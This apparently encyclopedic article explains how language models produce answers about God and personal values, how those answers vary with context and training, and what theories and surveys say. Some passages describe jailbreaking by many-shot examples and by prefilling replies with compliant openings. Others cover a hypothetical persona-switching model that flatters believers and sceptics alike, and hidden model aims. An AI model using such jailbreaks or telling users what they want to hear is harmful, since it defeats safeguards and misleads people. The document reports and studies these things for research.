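# Whether a language model's stated views on faith and personal values change with its conversation and training data

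## How a language model produces an answer about belief

When someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude "Do you believe in God?", the reply comes from a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model may politely decline to take sides, answer "No", or survey the arguments. It may answer differently after an hour's conversation about prayer, and so may next year's version. Researchers have begun to measure how much these answers change and what changes them, but their results are hard to understand without some idea of how the model produces an answer.

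### From scores to words

A language model works with tokens, which are chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. There is no separate step for consulting an opinion, so whatever the model has picked up about God, computers and polite conversation affects the reply only through those scores.

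The usual rule for turning scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives in a form equivalent to this one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{e^{s_1/T} + e^{s_2/T} + \cdots + e^{s_V/T}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that token k comes next, $s_k$ is its score, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

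Suppose only three tokens have any real chance of opening the reply to "Do you believe in God?": "As" (the start of "As an AI, I don't hold religious beliefs") with a score of 3, "No" with a score of 2, and "Yes" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 30.2, and each token's probability is its share of that sum. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores and the gaps between them before the exponentials are taken, while a temperature of 2 halves both.

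| Opening token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "As" | 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| "No" | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| "Yes" | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score. Barolo describes the resulting text as dull and repetitive, which is why most systems draw a token at random according to the probabilities, a step called sampling. If a hundred people asked this imaginary model the same question at a temperature of 1, roughly 67 would see a reply that opens with "As", 24 with "No" and 9 with "Yes". Any two of those replies would open differently about 49% of the time, and at a temperature of 0.5 they would still do so 23% of the time. Getting different answers on Monday and Tuesday is therefore very weak evidence that anything changed in between.

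The first token also affects the rest of the answer. If a model begins with "Yes", it predicts the following tokens from text that includes that word, so a defence of belief becomes the likely continuation. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophy paper, calls this path-dependence and points out that at any temperature above zero it can lead a model to give inconsistent answers to the same question. Answers that begin differently can still express much the same position, as with "As an AI, I have no religious beliefs" and "No, I'm a computer program".

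A language model can give different replies to the same question even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues asked one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies differed because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different score. When the team replaced the relevant routines with ones whose results don't depend on the number of requests,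 all 1,000 replies were the same.

For a question about belief, the size of this effect depends on how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in the probabilities themselves and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that opens with "As an AI" 99 times in 100 would hardly be affected. In the invented example, the probabilities of "As" and "No" are both between 0.2 and 0.8.

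Outside users can no longer set the temperature on some recent models. OpenAI removed the setting from GPT-5, as Barolo notes, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 states that the service returns an error for any value other than the default. To find out how firm an answer is on such a model, researchers have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. These models also tend to generate "thinking" text before the visible reply, and users cannot switch it off on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The model then chooses between "As", "No" and "Yes" based partly on this text, which the user may never see.

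### Where the scores come from

The model calculates the scores from the text so far and its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and other writing. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights so that this token would have had a higher probability. The text includes sermons, atheist forums and opinion polls, and training on each makes similar sentences more likely in similar contexts. Barolo cites Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens, as a rare case in which the makers published everything (85.3% of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web). The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep the detailed composition of their training data private,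 so an outsider can seldom trace a model's answer about God to particular texts.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given "Do you believe in God?" on its own, a base model may continue with another survey question, or with a believer's or an atheist's reply on a web forum. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain how developers made usable chatbots from base models without further training. They formatted the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", sometimes preceded by example conversations (fourteen in one early system), and had the model complete the Assistant's turn. If the Assistant has been helpful in all fourteen examples, another helpful reply is the most probable continuation.

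Developers now also train the model on such dialogues. This second phase is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model practises next-token prediction again, this time on questions paired with good answers. According to Barolo, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, was trained on roughly 13,000 human-written examples; newer systems often use millions, many of them synthetic. Next comes training on human preferences. People compare several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model's weights so that answers the second model scores highly become more probable. If people regularly prefer "As an AI, I don't hold religious beliefs" to "Yes, I do", the language model's score for "As" as the first word after this question goes up and its score for "Yes" goes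 down. At this stage, developers also apply their own rules about when a model should offer an opinion by choosing which answers to reward.

Marks and colleagues interpret post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can simulate. On any interpretation, the answer "As an AI" is largely a product of training. It may well be accurate, but its regular appearance is at least as much evidence about the training as about any reasoning the model has done about God.

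### What a conversation changes and what training changes

The text that the model predicts from is its context, and the user's question is often the smallest part of it. Before the conversation starts, the company that runs the chatbot can add a system prompt, which the University of Virginia describes as a hidden prompt that sets rules of behaviour, such as tone and role, for the whole conversation. A religious publisher could use one to have the model answer as a catechist. The application may also search a collection of documents and insert the passages that match the question. If it has a memory feature, it saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the context of later ones. The earlier turns of the present conversation come next, followed by the user's question, such as "Do you believe in God?". All this has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text that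 the model can process at once. For Claude Opus 5 the maximum is a million tokens, or about 3.5 million characters of English. Barolo reports that models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a long context than to its middle.

The model retains nothing from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their own software to Claude, explains that the software normally resends the full conversation with every new message. (With a trial feature, Anthropic's servers can hold the conversation for a few minutes so that the software doesn't have to resend it.) Claude need not have written the earlier replies. A researcher can write "Yes, I have always believed in God" into the model's side of the conversation, ask a follow-up question, and see whether the next answer is consistent with it. This has no real equivalent in people, who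 can't so easily be given a past they never had.

A conversation changes only the model's context, whereas fine-tuning, which is any further training on chosen examples or rewards, changes its weights. Both can have the same visible effect. Suppose a user of the imaginary model has spent twenty turns describing how prayer saved her marriage, and that with this text in the context the scores become 2 for "As", 1 for "No" and 3 for "Yes". At a temperature of 1, the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.09 to 0.67. A developer who fine-tuned the same model on devotional writing might get exactly those scores for the bare question. Opening a new conversation with no memory or attached documents distinguishes the two cases, because only the effect of fine-tuning remains, and it remains for every user.

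Developers may later use conversations as training data, but a conversation then changes the weights only through that separate round of training. Many experimenters fine-tune with LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional sets of numbers used in the calculation. These additions affect every conversation while they are attached, so they count as a change of weights here.

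### Stable across what?

A model's answer is stable if it stays the same when something else changes, and at least four things can change.

The least demanding test of stability is to repeat the same question in the same context. The result depends mostly on how strongly the model's probabilities favor one answer. A harder test is to reword the question. "Do you believe in God?" and "Is it your belief that God exists?" should get the same answer. The experimenter has to judge what counts as a rewording, because "Does God exist?" is a question about the world rather than about the model. *LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool with a separate mode for each test. One sends an identical prompt between three and twenty times, and the other makes minor changes to the prompt.

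*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, a 2026 study, measured how often a model's output changes when a prompt is repeated exactly and when it is reworded. At temperature 0, exact repeats gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 9% for Meta's llama3.1-8b. With reworded prompts, the figures rose to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. Because two different texts can take the same position, these figures are an upper limit on how often the position changed.

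An answer is stable across conversations if it stays the same when the context around the question changes, such as when there is a different user, a different system prompt or fifty earlier turns. An answer can pass the first two tests and still fail this one, because neither of them changes the rest of the context.

Stability across versions means that answers stay the same when a model's weights change, which can happen without the user knowing. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 June 2026 the company updated "chat-latest", a fixed name that points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses. Software that sent "chat-latest" a question about God on 23 June and again on 25 June may have reached two different models. Default behaviour also changes between versions. For example, Anthropic tells developers to expect longer visible replies from Claude Opus 5 than from Claude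 Opus 4.8 and to adjust their prompts. Only a repeated test can show whether answers about faith change too.

### Drift and revision

A model's stated view is what it says when someone asks for its opinion or belief. The term leaves open whether the model has a belief behind the words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* supports this caution by arguing that the phrasings a human speaker freely chooses among all express the same belief, while the tokens a model samples from need not. The difference is greatest when the probabilities are spread over incompatible answers, such as "No" and "Yes" in the example, and smaller when nearly every sample takes the same position.

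A model's stated views can change during a conversation through drift or revision. Drift is a change that no new evidence or argument justifies, while revision follows from relevant new evidence or argument. A model drifts if it first says that it has no religious beliefs, then says that it feels God's presence after the user has expressed disappointment three times. It revises its view if it first calls a proof of God's existence valid, then withdraws the claim when the user points out a missing premise. Refusing to withdraw the claim would be a mistake. In both cases new text enters the context and changes the scores, so telling drift from revision requires judging whether the new text is a good reason for the new answer.

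Anyone can check whether a message gives a model a good reason to change its answer to an arithmetic question. People disagree about this on questions of faith, because a believer may count an account of answered prayer as evidence and a sceptic may not. An experimenter who wants to report drift in a model's religious views therefore has to decide beforehand which messages count as reasons, and has to ask the same question enough times before and after the conversation to distinguish drift from random variation in the answers.

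## Theories of what a model's stated view is

Suppose the imaginary model from the previous section replies "Yes, I believe in God". Its scores explain how it produced those words, but researchers disagree about what the words express. They could express the opinion of a character that the conversation has prompted the model to play, a lasting tendency that the model acquired in training, or nobody's opinion. Depending on which is right, experimenters should expect different results when they change the question, the conversation or the training data.

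### Models as simulators of characters

A model trained to predict text has to predict what a preacher would say next to continue a sermon well. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed thinking of such a model as a simulator, and of the characters who speak in its text as "simulacra". Researchers now usually call these characters personas. A persona has traits and opinions, and the model answers in its voice.

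Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed the idea into a way of talking about chatbots, in which a chatbot that answers as a helpful assistant is playing a part. They compare the language model to a performer in improvised theatre, because it doesn't commit to a single part as an actor who has studied one beforehand does. At each point, every character that fits the text so far remains possible, some more probable than others, and each new line of dialogue narrows the range.

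They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot has nowhere to keep an object unless it writes one down (in hidden "thinking" text, for example), so it makes up answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. An experimenter can run the same test on faith by keeping a conversation about prayer fixed and regenerating only the final answer to "Do you believe in God?". If both "Yes" and "No" appear, the earlier turns hadn't settled the answer.

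Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the underlying model has no beliefs or preferences of its own, and that there is no "true authentic voice" to uncover. A user who talks a chatbot into professing faith or atheism has therefore not discovered what it secretly thinks. But their argument mainly concerns base models, and today's chatbots have had extensive post-training.

### The persona selection model

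Marks and colleagues at Anthropic apply the same idea to models after post-training. They call their version the persona selection model and do not claim that it is original. Pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, shifting weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the rewarded answer and away from the rest. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation and random sampling still affect which version of the Assistant replies. Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in all contexts.

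On this account, a developer can influence a model's answers about God without any training example that mentions God. If the examples show someone curious, kind and wary of dogma, the model will tend to answer religious questions as such a person would. The best evidence for this effect comes from other subjects. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of American states as 38. A person who used those names would probably have lived at that time, although the names have no logical connection with the number of states.

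They also cite experiments in which researchers train a model to write insecure code. The model may then express a wish to harm people, but this broad change disappears if the user in each training example has asked for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but it implies something different about the character who wrote it. The difference in results is hard to explain if the model merely copies its examples.

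The behavioural evidence is weaker. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", which Marks and colleagues take as a sign that the model draws on human personas to simulate the Assistant. But the phrase is so common in writing about evolution that a model might produce it without simulating anyone. A stronger example is the Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer, because developers are unlikely to have rewarded that claim.

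Research on models' internal activity also gives some support to the view that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in that of post-trained ones. Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may be biased, because whatever a model inherits from pretraining may also be the easiest part for researchers to interpret.

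Some behaviour doesn't look like any persona's. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then apologised and said the equation was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and did it badly, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. This may be right, but it makes the account difficult to refute, because humanlike answers confirm it and bizarre answers count as poor acting. A model that affirms God's existence in one sentence and denies it in the next could be portraying a confused speaker well or a firm one badly, and we can't tell which from the transcript alone.

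Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the model has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism that switches between personas. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, such a mechanism could supply a devout persona to believers and a secular one to sceptics. Each persona would be sincere within the fiction, and the pattern would show up only when someone compared conversations.

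### The mixture as a formula

The persona account has a simple mathematical form:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{personas}} P(\text{persona} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{persona}, \text{context})$$

The probability of an answer is the average of the probabilities that each persona would give it, weighted by how likely that persona is in the current context.

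A hypothetical model can answer "Do you believe in God?" as a neutral assistant (weight 0.90), a devout speaker (0.06) or a secular speaker (0.04). The probabilities that these personas answer "Yes, I believe" are 0.02, 0.95 and 0.05, respectively. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.018 for the neutral assistant, 0.057 for the devout speaker and 0.002 for the secular speaker, so the model answers yes about 8% of the time. About three quarters of those answers come from the devout speaker, despite its small weight.

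Suppose that the user begins with a message about her prayer group, and that such a message is 20 times more likely in a conversation with the devout speaker than with either of the others. Bayes' rule multiplies the devout speaker's weight by 20 and then scales all three weights down so that they add up to 1. The new weights are 0.42, 0.56 and 0.02, which raise the chance of "Yes, I believe" to 0.54 without changing how each persona would answer.

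Fine-tuning changes the starting weights instead. Training on devotional writing might set them at 0.42, 0.56 and 0.02. A developer who wants a neutral chatbot raises the neutral assistant's weight. The table compares the original model with one whose post-training has raised that weight to 0.999, leaving 0.0006 for the devout speaker and 0.0004 for the secular one. Each further message about prayer again multiplies the devout speaker's weight by 20.

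| Messages about prayer | Chance of "Yes, I believe" if the neutral assistant starts at 0.90 | if it starts at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

A researcher who tried only one message would call the second model stable. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain "many-shot jailbreaks", in which a user fills the context with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests. In their explanation, enough examples become overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

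The formula is idealised in several ways. It sums over only three speakers, while Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, integrate over all the states a speaker might be in, including emotions, beliefs and goals. They add that a few traits barely narrow down who a speaker is, so "a devout speaker" may be a Catholic in one run and a Muslim in the next. They don't consider this an error by the model, since the description fits both. They derive the match between a base model's mixture and real human speakers only for an ideal case, where the training text is representative and training has fully converged.

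The formula also does not describe how the model works internally. *R$^2$A* (2026) divides a model's behaviour in much the same way, into selecting a persona and "realizing" it in text, but notes that a model need not have a separate part for each step. Because the formula is a general rule of probability, it holds for any sorting of speakers into groups, however arbitrary. A researcher who invents the personas after seeing the answers can therefore make the account fit almost any result. The account becomes testable only when someone specifies in advance which personas a context should favour and what they would say.

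### Noise, perspectives and lasting dispositions

The most sceptical rival theory is that the answer is noise from a text generator with no view behind it. In a familiar version, language models are "stochastic parrots" that learn to predict the next word and represent nothing about the world. The crudest form of the theory, in which answers are independent random draws, is easy to test. Suppose the invented model has just said that it believes in God, and the user then asks whether God hears prayers. Each persona is as likely to say yes to this question as to the first. If the answers were independent, the chance of a second yes would still be 8%. Under the mixture it is 71%, because the first yes makes it much more likely that the devout persona is talking.

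Models tend to continue a reply as they began it. Marks and colleagues mention that users get answers to harmful requests by starting the model's reply with words like "Sure, I'm happy to help you", after which the model usually keeps helping. A more careful sceptic can accept this and say that the model has learned which sentences go together, without any character behind them. But if the learned connections link topics as distant as bird names and the number of states, this sceptic and the persona theorist will make nearly the same predictions and disagree mainly about whether to call the pattern a character.

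Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, think that "character" is too narrow a term. They describe a model as a mixture of perspectives, each with its own values, knowledge and abilities. A perspective need not belong to a person, and their examples include a log file written by an automatic process and code written by thousands of people. On their account, every question put to a model brings some perspective with it, because even the choice of language does.

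They therefore expect text unrelated to values to shift a model's values, often unpredictably. They found such shifts in a ChatGPT model from March 2023 when they placed the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article about a music genre before a values questionnaire, or presented the questions as computer code. A persona theorist can reply that the code format suggests a programmer, but that reply is weak unless it predicts which values will move and in which direction. The questionnaires covered personal values, cultural values and personality, and did not ask whether God exists.

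A third rival theory is that post-training gives the model lasting dispositions that no longer depend much on context. Kang and colleagues come close to this view. They think that the mixture describes base models well, but that developers train chatbots for predictability and a consistent voice until the "personality" hardly depends on context at all. In the table, such a model would start so near to 1 on the neutral assistant that no ordinary conversation could move it.

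*How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, favours whatever strategy earns the reward, whether or not any humanlike persona would use it. Its main evidence is that enough of this training can make a model's written reasoning harder to read and less faithful to how the model reached its answer. If training only chose among existing characters, the reasoning should stay broadly human. The argument is strongest for tasks with clear scores, such as mathematics and programming. It is less clear what nonhuman strategy a reward would teach for answering "Do you believe in God?", unless the reward were the user's approval.

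An experiment by Marks and colleagues also seems to favour lasting dispositions. They wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin, then set a harmless probability puzzle if it lands heads or ask for a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. They stopped the text just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Because the model was continuing the user's message, the preference appeared outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues say that the Assistant's traits may have carried over to the other speakers the model writes, or that the model itself may have acquired the preference.

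If a religious view is a disposition of this sort, it should persist through unrelated text and a devout conversation, but change when the developer retrains the model. It might also show up in stories the model writes. The coin experiment does not show that any model has such a disposition about God. Developers deliberately and heavily train models to refuse to help poison people, and they may give views about God much less attention.

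### What a belief would require

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and context causes more problems for some of their theories than for others. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders the main theories by how much they require of a believer's internal structure, from dispositionalism and interpretationism to representationalism.

According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be inclined to act in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, which the paper quotes, you believe that P if you are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if P and your other beliefs were true. A woman who believes that God answers prayers, and who wants her sick friend to recover, is likely to pray. Saying "yes" to a survey question is only a small part of this. A chatbot would need the corresponding tendencies in its other work, for example when it plans someone's week or advises a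 worried parent. A model that professes faith to believers and doubt to sceptics does have a stable disposition, namely to match its company, but that is not a disposition to act as if God exists. (Some dispositionalists also require tendencies to have certain experiences, which no transcript could establish.)

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing it is part of the best overall explanation of what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the crucial issue for language models is whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. An interpreter of the invented model also has to decide whether to interpret all its conversations together or just one. Across all its conversations, the model answers yes 8% of the time to a stranger and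 54% of the time after one message about prayer, which neither "it believes" nor "it disbelieves" explains very well. Within one long conversation with the devout speaker, "it believes" might explain almost everything.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to this entity, which leaves open whether it has beliefs in the full sense. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a post that explains his view, compares the entity to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even though many machines around the world keep it going. Chalmers uses the word "thread" for the sequence of machines that pass the conversation along. In his view, the interlocutor persists if its persona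 is consistent enough throughout the thread.

If he is right, opposite answers about God in two conversations needn't be any more inconsistent than opposite answers from two people. A reversal halfway through one conversation would be more serious, because it would cast doubt on whether there had been a single interlocutor. Experiments that use a new conversation for every question would then measure how much views vary between interlocutors. Longer conversations would be needed to measure how stable any one interlocutor's views are.

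Representationalists hold that a belief requires an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and functions as a belief, not just suitable behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation: the state carries information, causes behaviour, takes part in sensible reasoning, has a structure that mirrors what it represents, and arose through selection. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without ever describing the board. A separate program that read the model's internal activity could identify whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers can alter the relevant activity and see whether the model's moves change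 to suit the altered board.

This is good evidence against the parrot account, at least for Othello, but it doesn't yet show that the model has beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a dictionary carries information about the world without knowing anything, and that even in minds that have beliefs, not every representation is a belief. A novelist writing a priest's lines represents God as existing but may be an atheist. A language model predicting those lines may likewise represent God as existing without believing it. To attribute a belief to the model, a representationalist would want to find a state that stays the same whether the model speaks for the priest or an atheist, and that guides what it says when it speaks for neither.

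Researchers who look for such a state also have no agreed answer about whether God exists to check their program against, whereas the Othello team could check theirs against the actual board. A program that seems to detect the model's belief may really be detecting what most people in the training data believed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that the field lacks a rigorous account of what conditions a measurement of belief should satisfy on any subject, and proposes some drawn partly from decision theory and formal epistemology.

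### People's answers depend on context too

People's answers also change with context, and we don't usually conclude that they have no views, so drawing that conclusion about models may seem to hold them to a stricter standard. In a 1948 survey, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it followed a question about whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73% did.

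Survey researchers have explained such results. Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski (2000), in *The Psychology of Survey Response*, divide answering into interpreting the question, retrieving relevant memories and thoughts, forming a judgement, and fitting it to the available options. An earlier question can affect any of these steps. John Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, argues that on most political issues people have a mixture of considerations, many of them conflicting, and answer from those that come to mind at that moment rather than from a finished opinion. This resembles the mixture formula, with considerations in place of personas.

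People's answers also change with context, so a changed answer doesn't show that a model had no view. This resemblance is weaker evidence that models and people are alike. In the reporters' case, the earlier question reminded people that it seems unfair to demand access for your own reporters and refuse it to others. Changing your answer for that reason may well be revision rather than drift, whereas a paragraph about jazz gives nobody a reason to care more or less about tradition. Kovač and colleagues make much the same distinction when they set aside effects that are both common in people and easy to understand, such as repeating a user's opinion back to them. They also cite research in which people's values stay fairly stable across contexts and over their lives, and report that unrelated text changed a model's answers more than years of development change a person's.

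That comparison isn't quite fair. The model answered each question in a separate context, without seeing its earlier answers, while a person fills in the whole questionnaire and can remember theirs. People's answers may be stable partly because they want to be consistent.

The better reply to the objection is that a person's considerations come from one life. If you have gone to Mass every week for fifty years, nearly everything that comes to mind about God will support the same answer, and on Zaller's account you will give that answer whatever the interviewer asked first. A language model has learned from the writings of both lifelong churchgoers and lifelong atheists, and can produce a fluent answer from either. Post-training may or may not have given it a similarly one-sided set of considerations. To find out, researchers have to ask the same questions in many unrelated contexts, see whether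 the model's answers cluster around one position, and compare their spread with that of people's answers under similar conditions.

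## Surveys that ask the same value question in different ways

A simple way to test whether a model's answers cluster around one position is to ask the same question in separate conversations, with a small change to the wording, the order of the options, the form of the answer or the language. Replacing a word with a synonym is no reason to change a view on euthanasia, for example, so a changed answer is either random variation or a sign that the stated view depends on how the question is presented. Some researchers find large models about as consistent as people, while others find that relabelling an answer option can reverse a moral judgement. Most of their questions concern morals or politics, and very few concern religion.

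### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, wanted to know which people a model's answers resemble. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by Pew Research, an American polling organisation. Instead of having the model write a reply, they read off the probability it gave to each answer letter. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, Mormons and people over 65, using this score:

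$$\text{score} = \text{average over all questions of } \left(1 - \frac{W}{N-1}\right)$$

N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's probabilities would have to move to match the group's answers. Suppose a question about the importance of religion has four options, from "very" to "not at all", and everyone in a group answers "very". A model that always picks the next option is one step away out of a possible three and scores 0.67, while a model that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

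For text-davinci-003, one of the OpenAI models, the score was 0.694 for Protestants and 0.713 for atheists. On a four-option question, that gap of 0.019 is about six hundredths of the distance between adjacent options. Scores differed somewhat more across political groups, from 0.661 for very conservative Americans to 0.721 for liberals. The score averages over all the polls, which also covered subjects such as guns, privacy and health, so even a wide gap between Protestants and atheists would have been weak evidence about the model's religious views. Santurkar and colleagues found that this model and its predecessor expressed conservative views on religion, although both were liberal overall.

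### Four kinds of consistency

A model can resemble a group on average and still contradict itself from one question to the next. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested for such contradictions in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They had GPT-4 write questions on topics that are disputed or undisputed in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, and checked the results by hand. The set contains 8,005 questions on 335 topics, or 3,793 questions on 180 topics if translations aren't counted separately.

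Four tests compare each model's answers. The paraphrase test rewords one question, for example from "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" to "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" The topic test compares answers to related questions, such as whether euthanasia is acceptable and whether it should be legal. The third test compares multiple-choice answers with free-text answers, and the fourth compares answers in English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

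To measure inconsistency, Moore and colleagues take the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" under each wording, find the central set of probabilities that lies closest to all of them, and average the distances from that centre. The distance between two sets of probabilities, P and Q, comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

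Identical answers give 0. The paper reports a maximum of about 0.46 for two options, which matches the square root of D, so the invented examples below also take the square root.

| Chance of "yes", first wording | Second wording | Does the likelier answer change? | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Yes | 0.46 |
| 90% | 10% | Yes | 0.32 |
| 90% | 60% | No | 0.13 |
| 60% | 40% | Yes | 0.07 |
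| 50% | 50% | No | 0 |

The measure rates a move from 90% to 60% as more serious than a move from 60% to 40%, although only the second changes which answer is more likely. Counting how often the more likely answer changes would give the opposite ranking.

On this measure the larger models, those with at least 34 billion weights, were fairly consistent in all four tests. Across related questions on disputed American topics, the chat version of Meta's Llama 3 averaged 0.19, while 84 people averaged 0.29. Another 81 people answered rewordings of the same questions, and the models were at least as consistent as they were. But the averages conceal large differences between topics. Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Religious freedom was the other topic on which models were least consistent, and people were inconsistent on both. (A high score on a topic needn't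 mean incoherence, since someone can think euthanasia wrong and still want it to be legal.)

The comparison with people is biased in the models' favour. Moore and colleagues could read a model's probabilities, but they had only people's answers, which they had to treat as 100% "yes" or 100% "no". A person who is torn over euthanasia and says "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other scores 0.46, while an equally torn model that moves from 60% "yes" to 40% scores 0.07.

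Base models were generally more consistent than their fine-tuned versions, especially across related questions. The base version of Llama 3 averaged 0.12 and stayed between 0.07 and 0.20 on every topic, while the chat version ranged from 0 to 0.45. Post-training may have taught the chat model firm answers that conflict with one another. But the base model may also score well because its answers are less firm. The last row of the table shows that a model that gave "yes" and "no" equal chances on every question would look perfectly consistent.

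### Small changes that reverse the answer

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion using the Political Compass Test. This online questionnaire has 62 propositions, five of them about religion, and respondents must choose between four degrees of agreement and disagreement, with no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies that gave language models this test, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

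Without pressure to choose an answer, most of the ten models the researchers tested usually didn't choose one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave an invalid one about a quarter of the time. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 included arguments for both sides, and only six were plain refusals. Adding threats to the prompt ("or I will lose my job") made GPT-3.5 answer nearly every question but had almost no effect on GPT-4.

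Röttger and colleagues then reworded the question in ten ways for the two models that complied most, GPT-3.5 and a small model from Mistral. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's model did so on 14.

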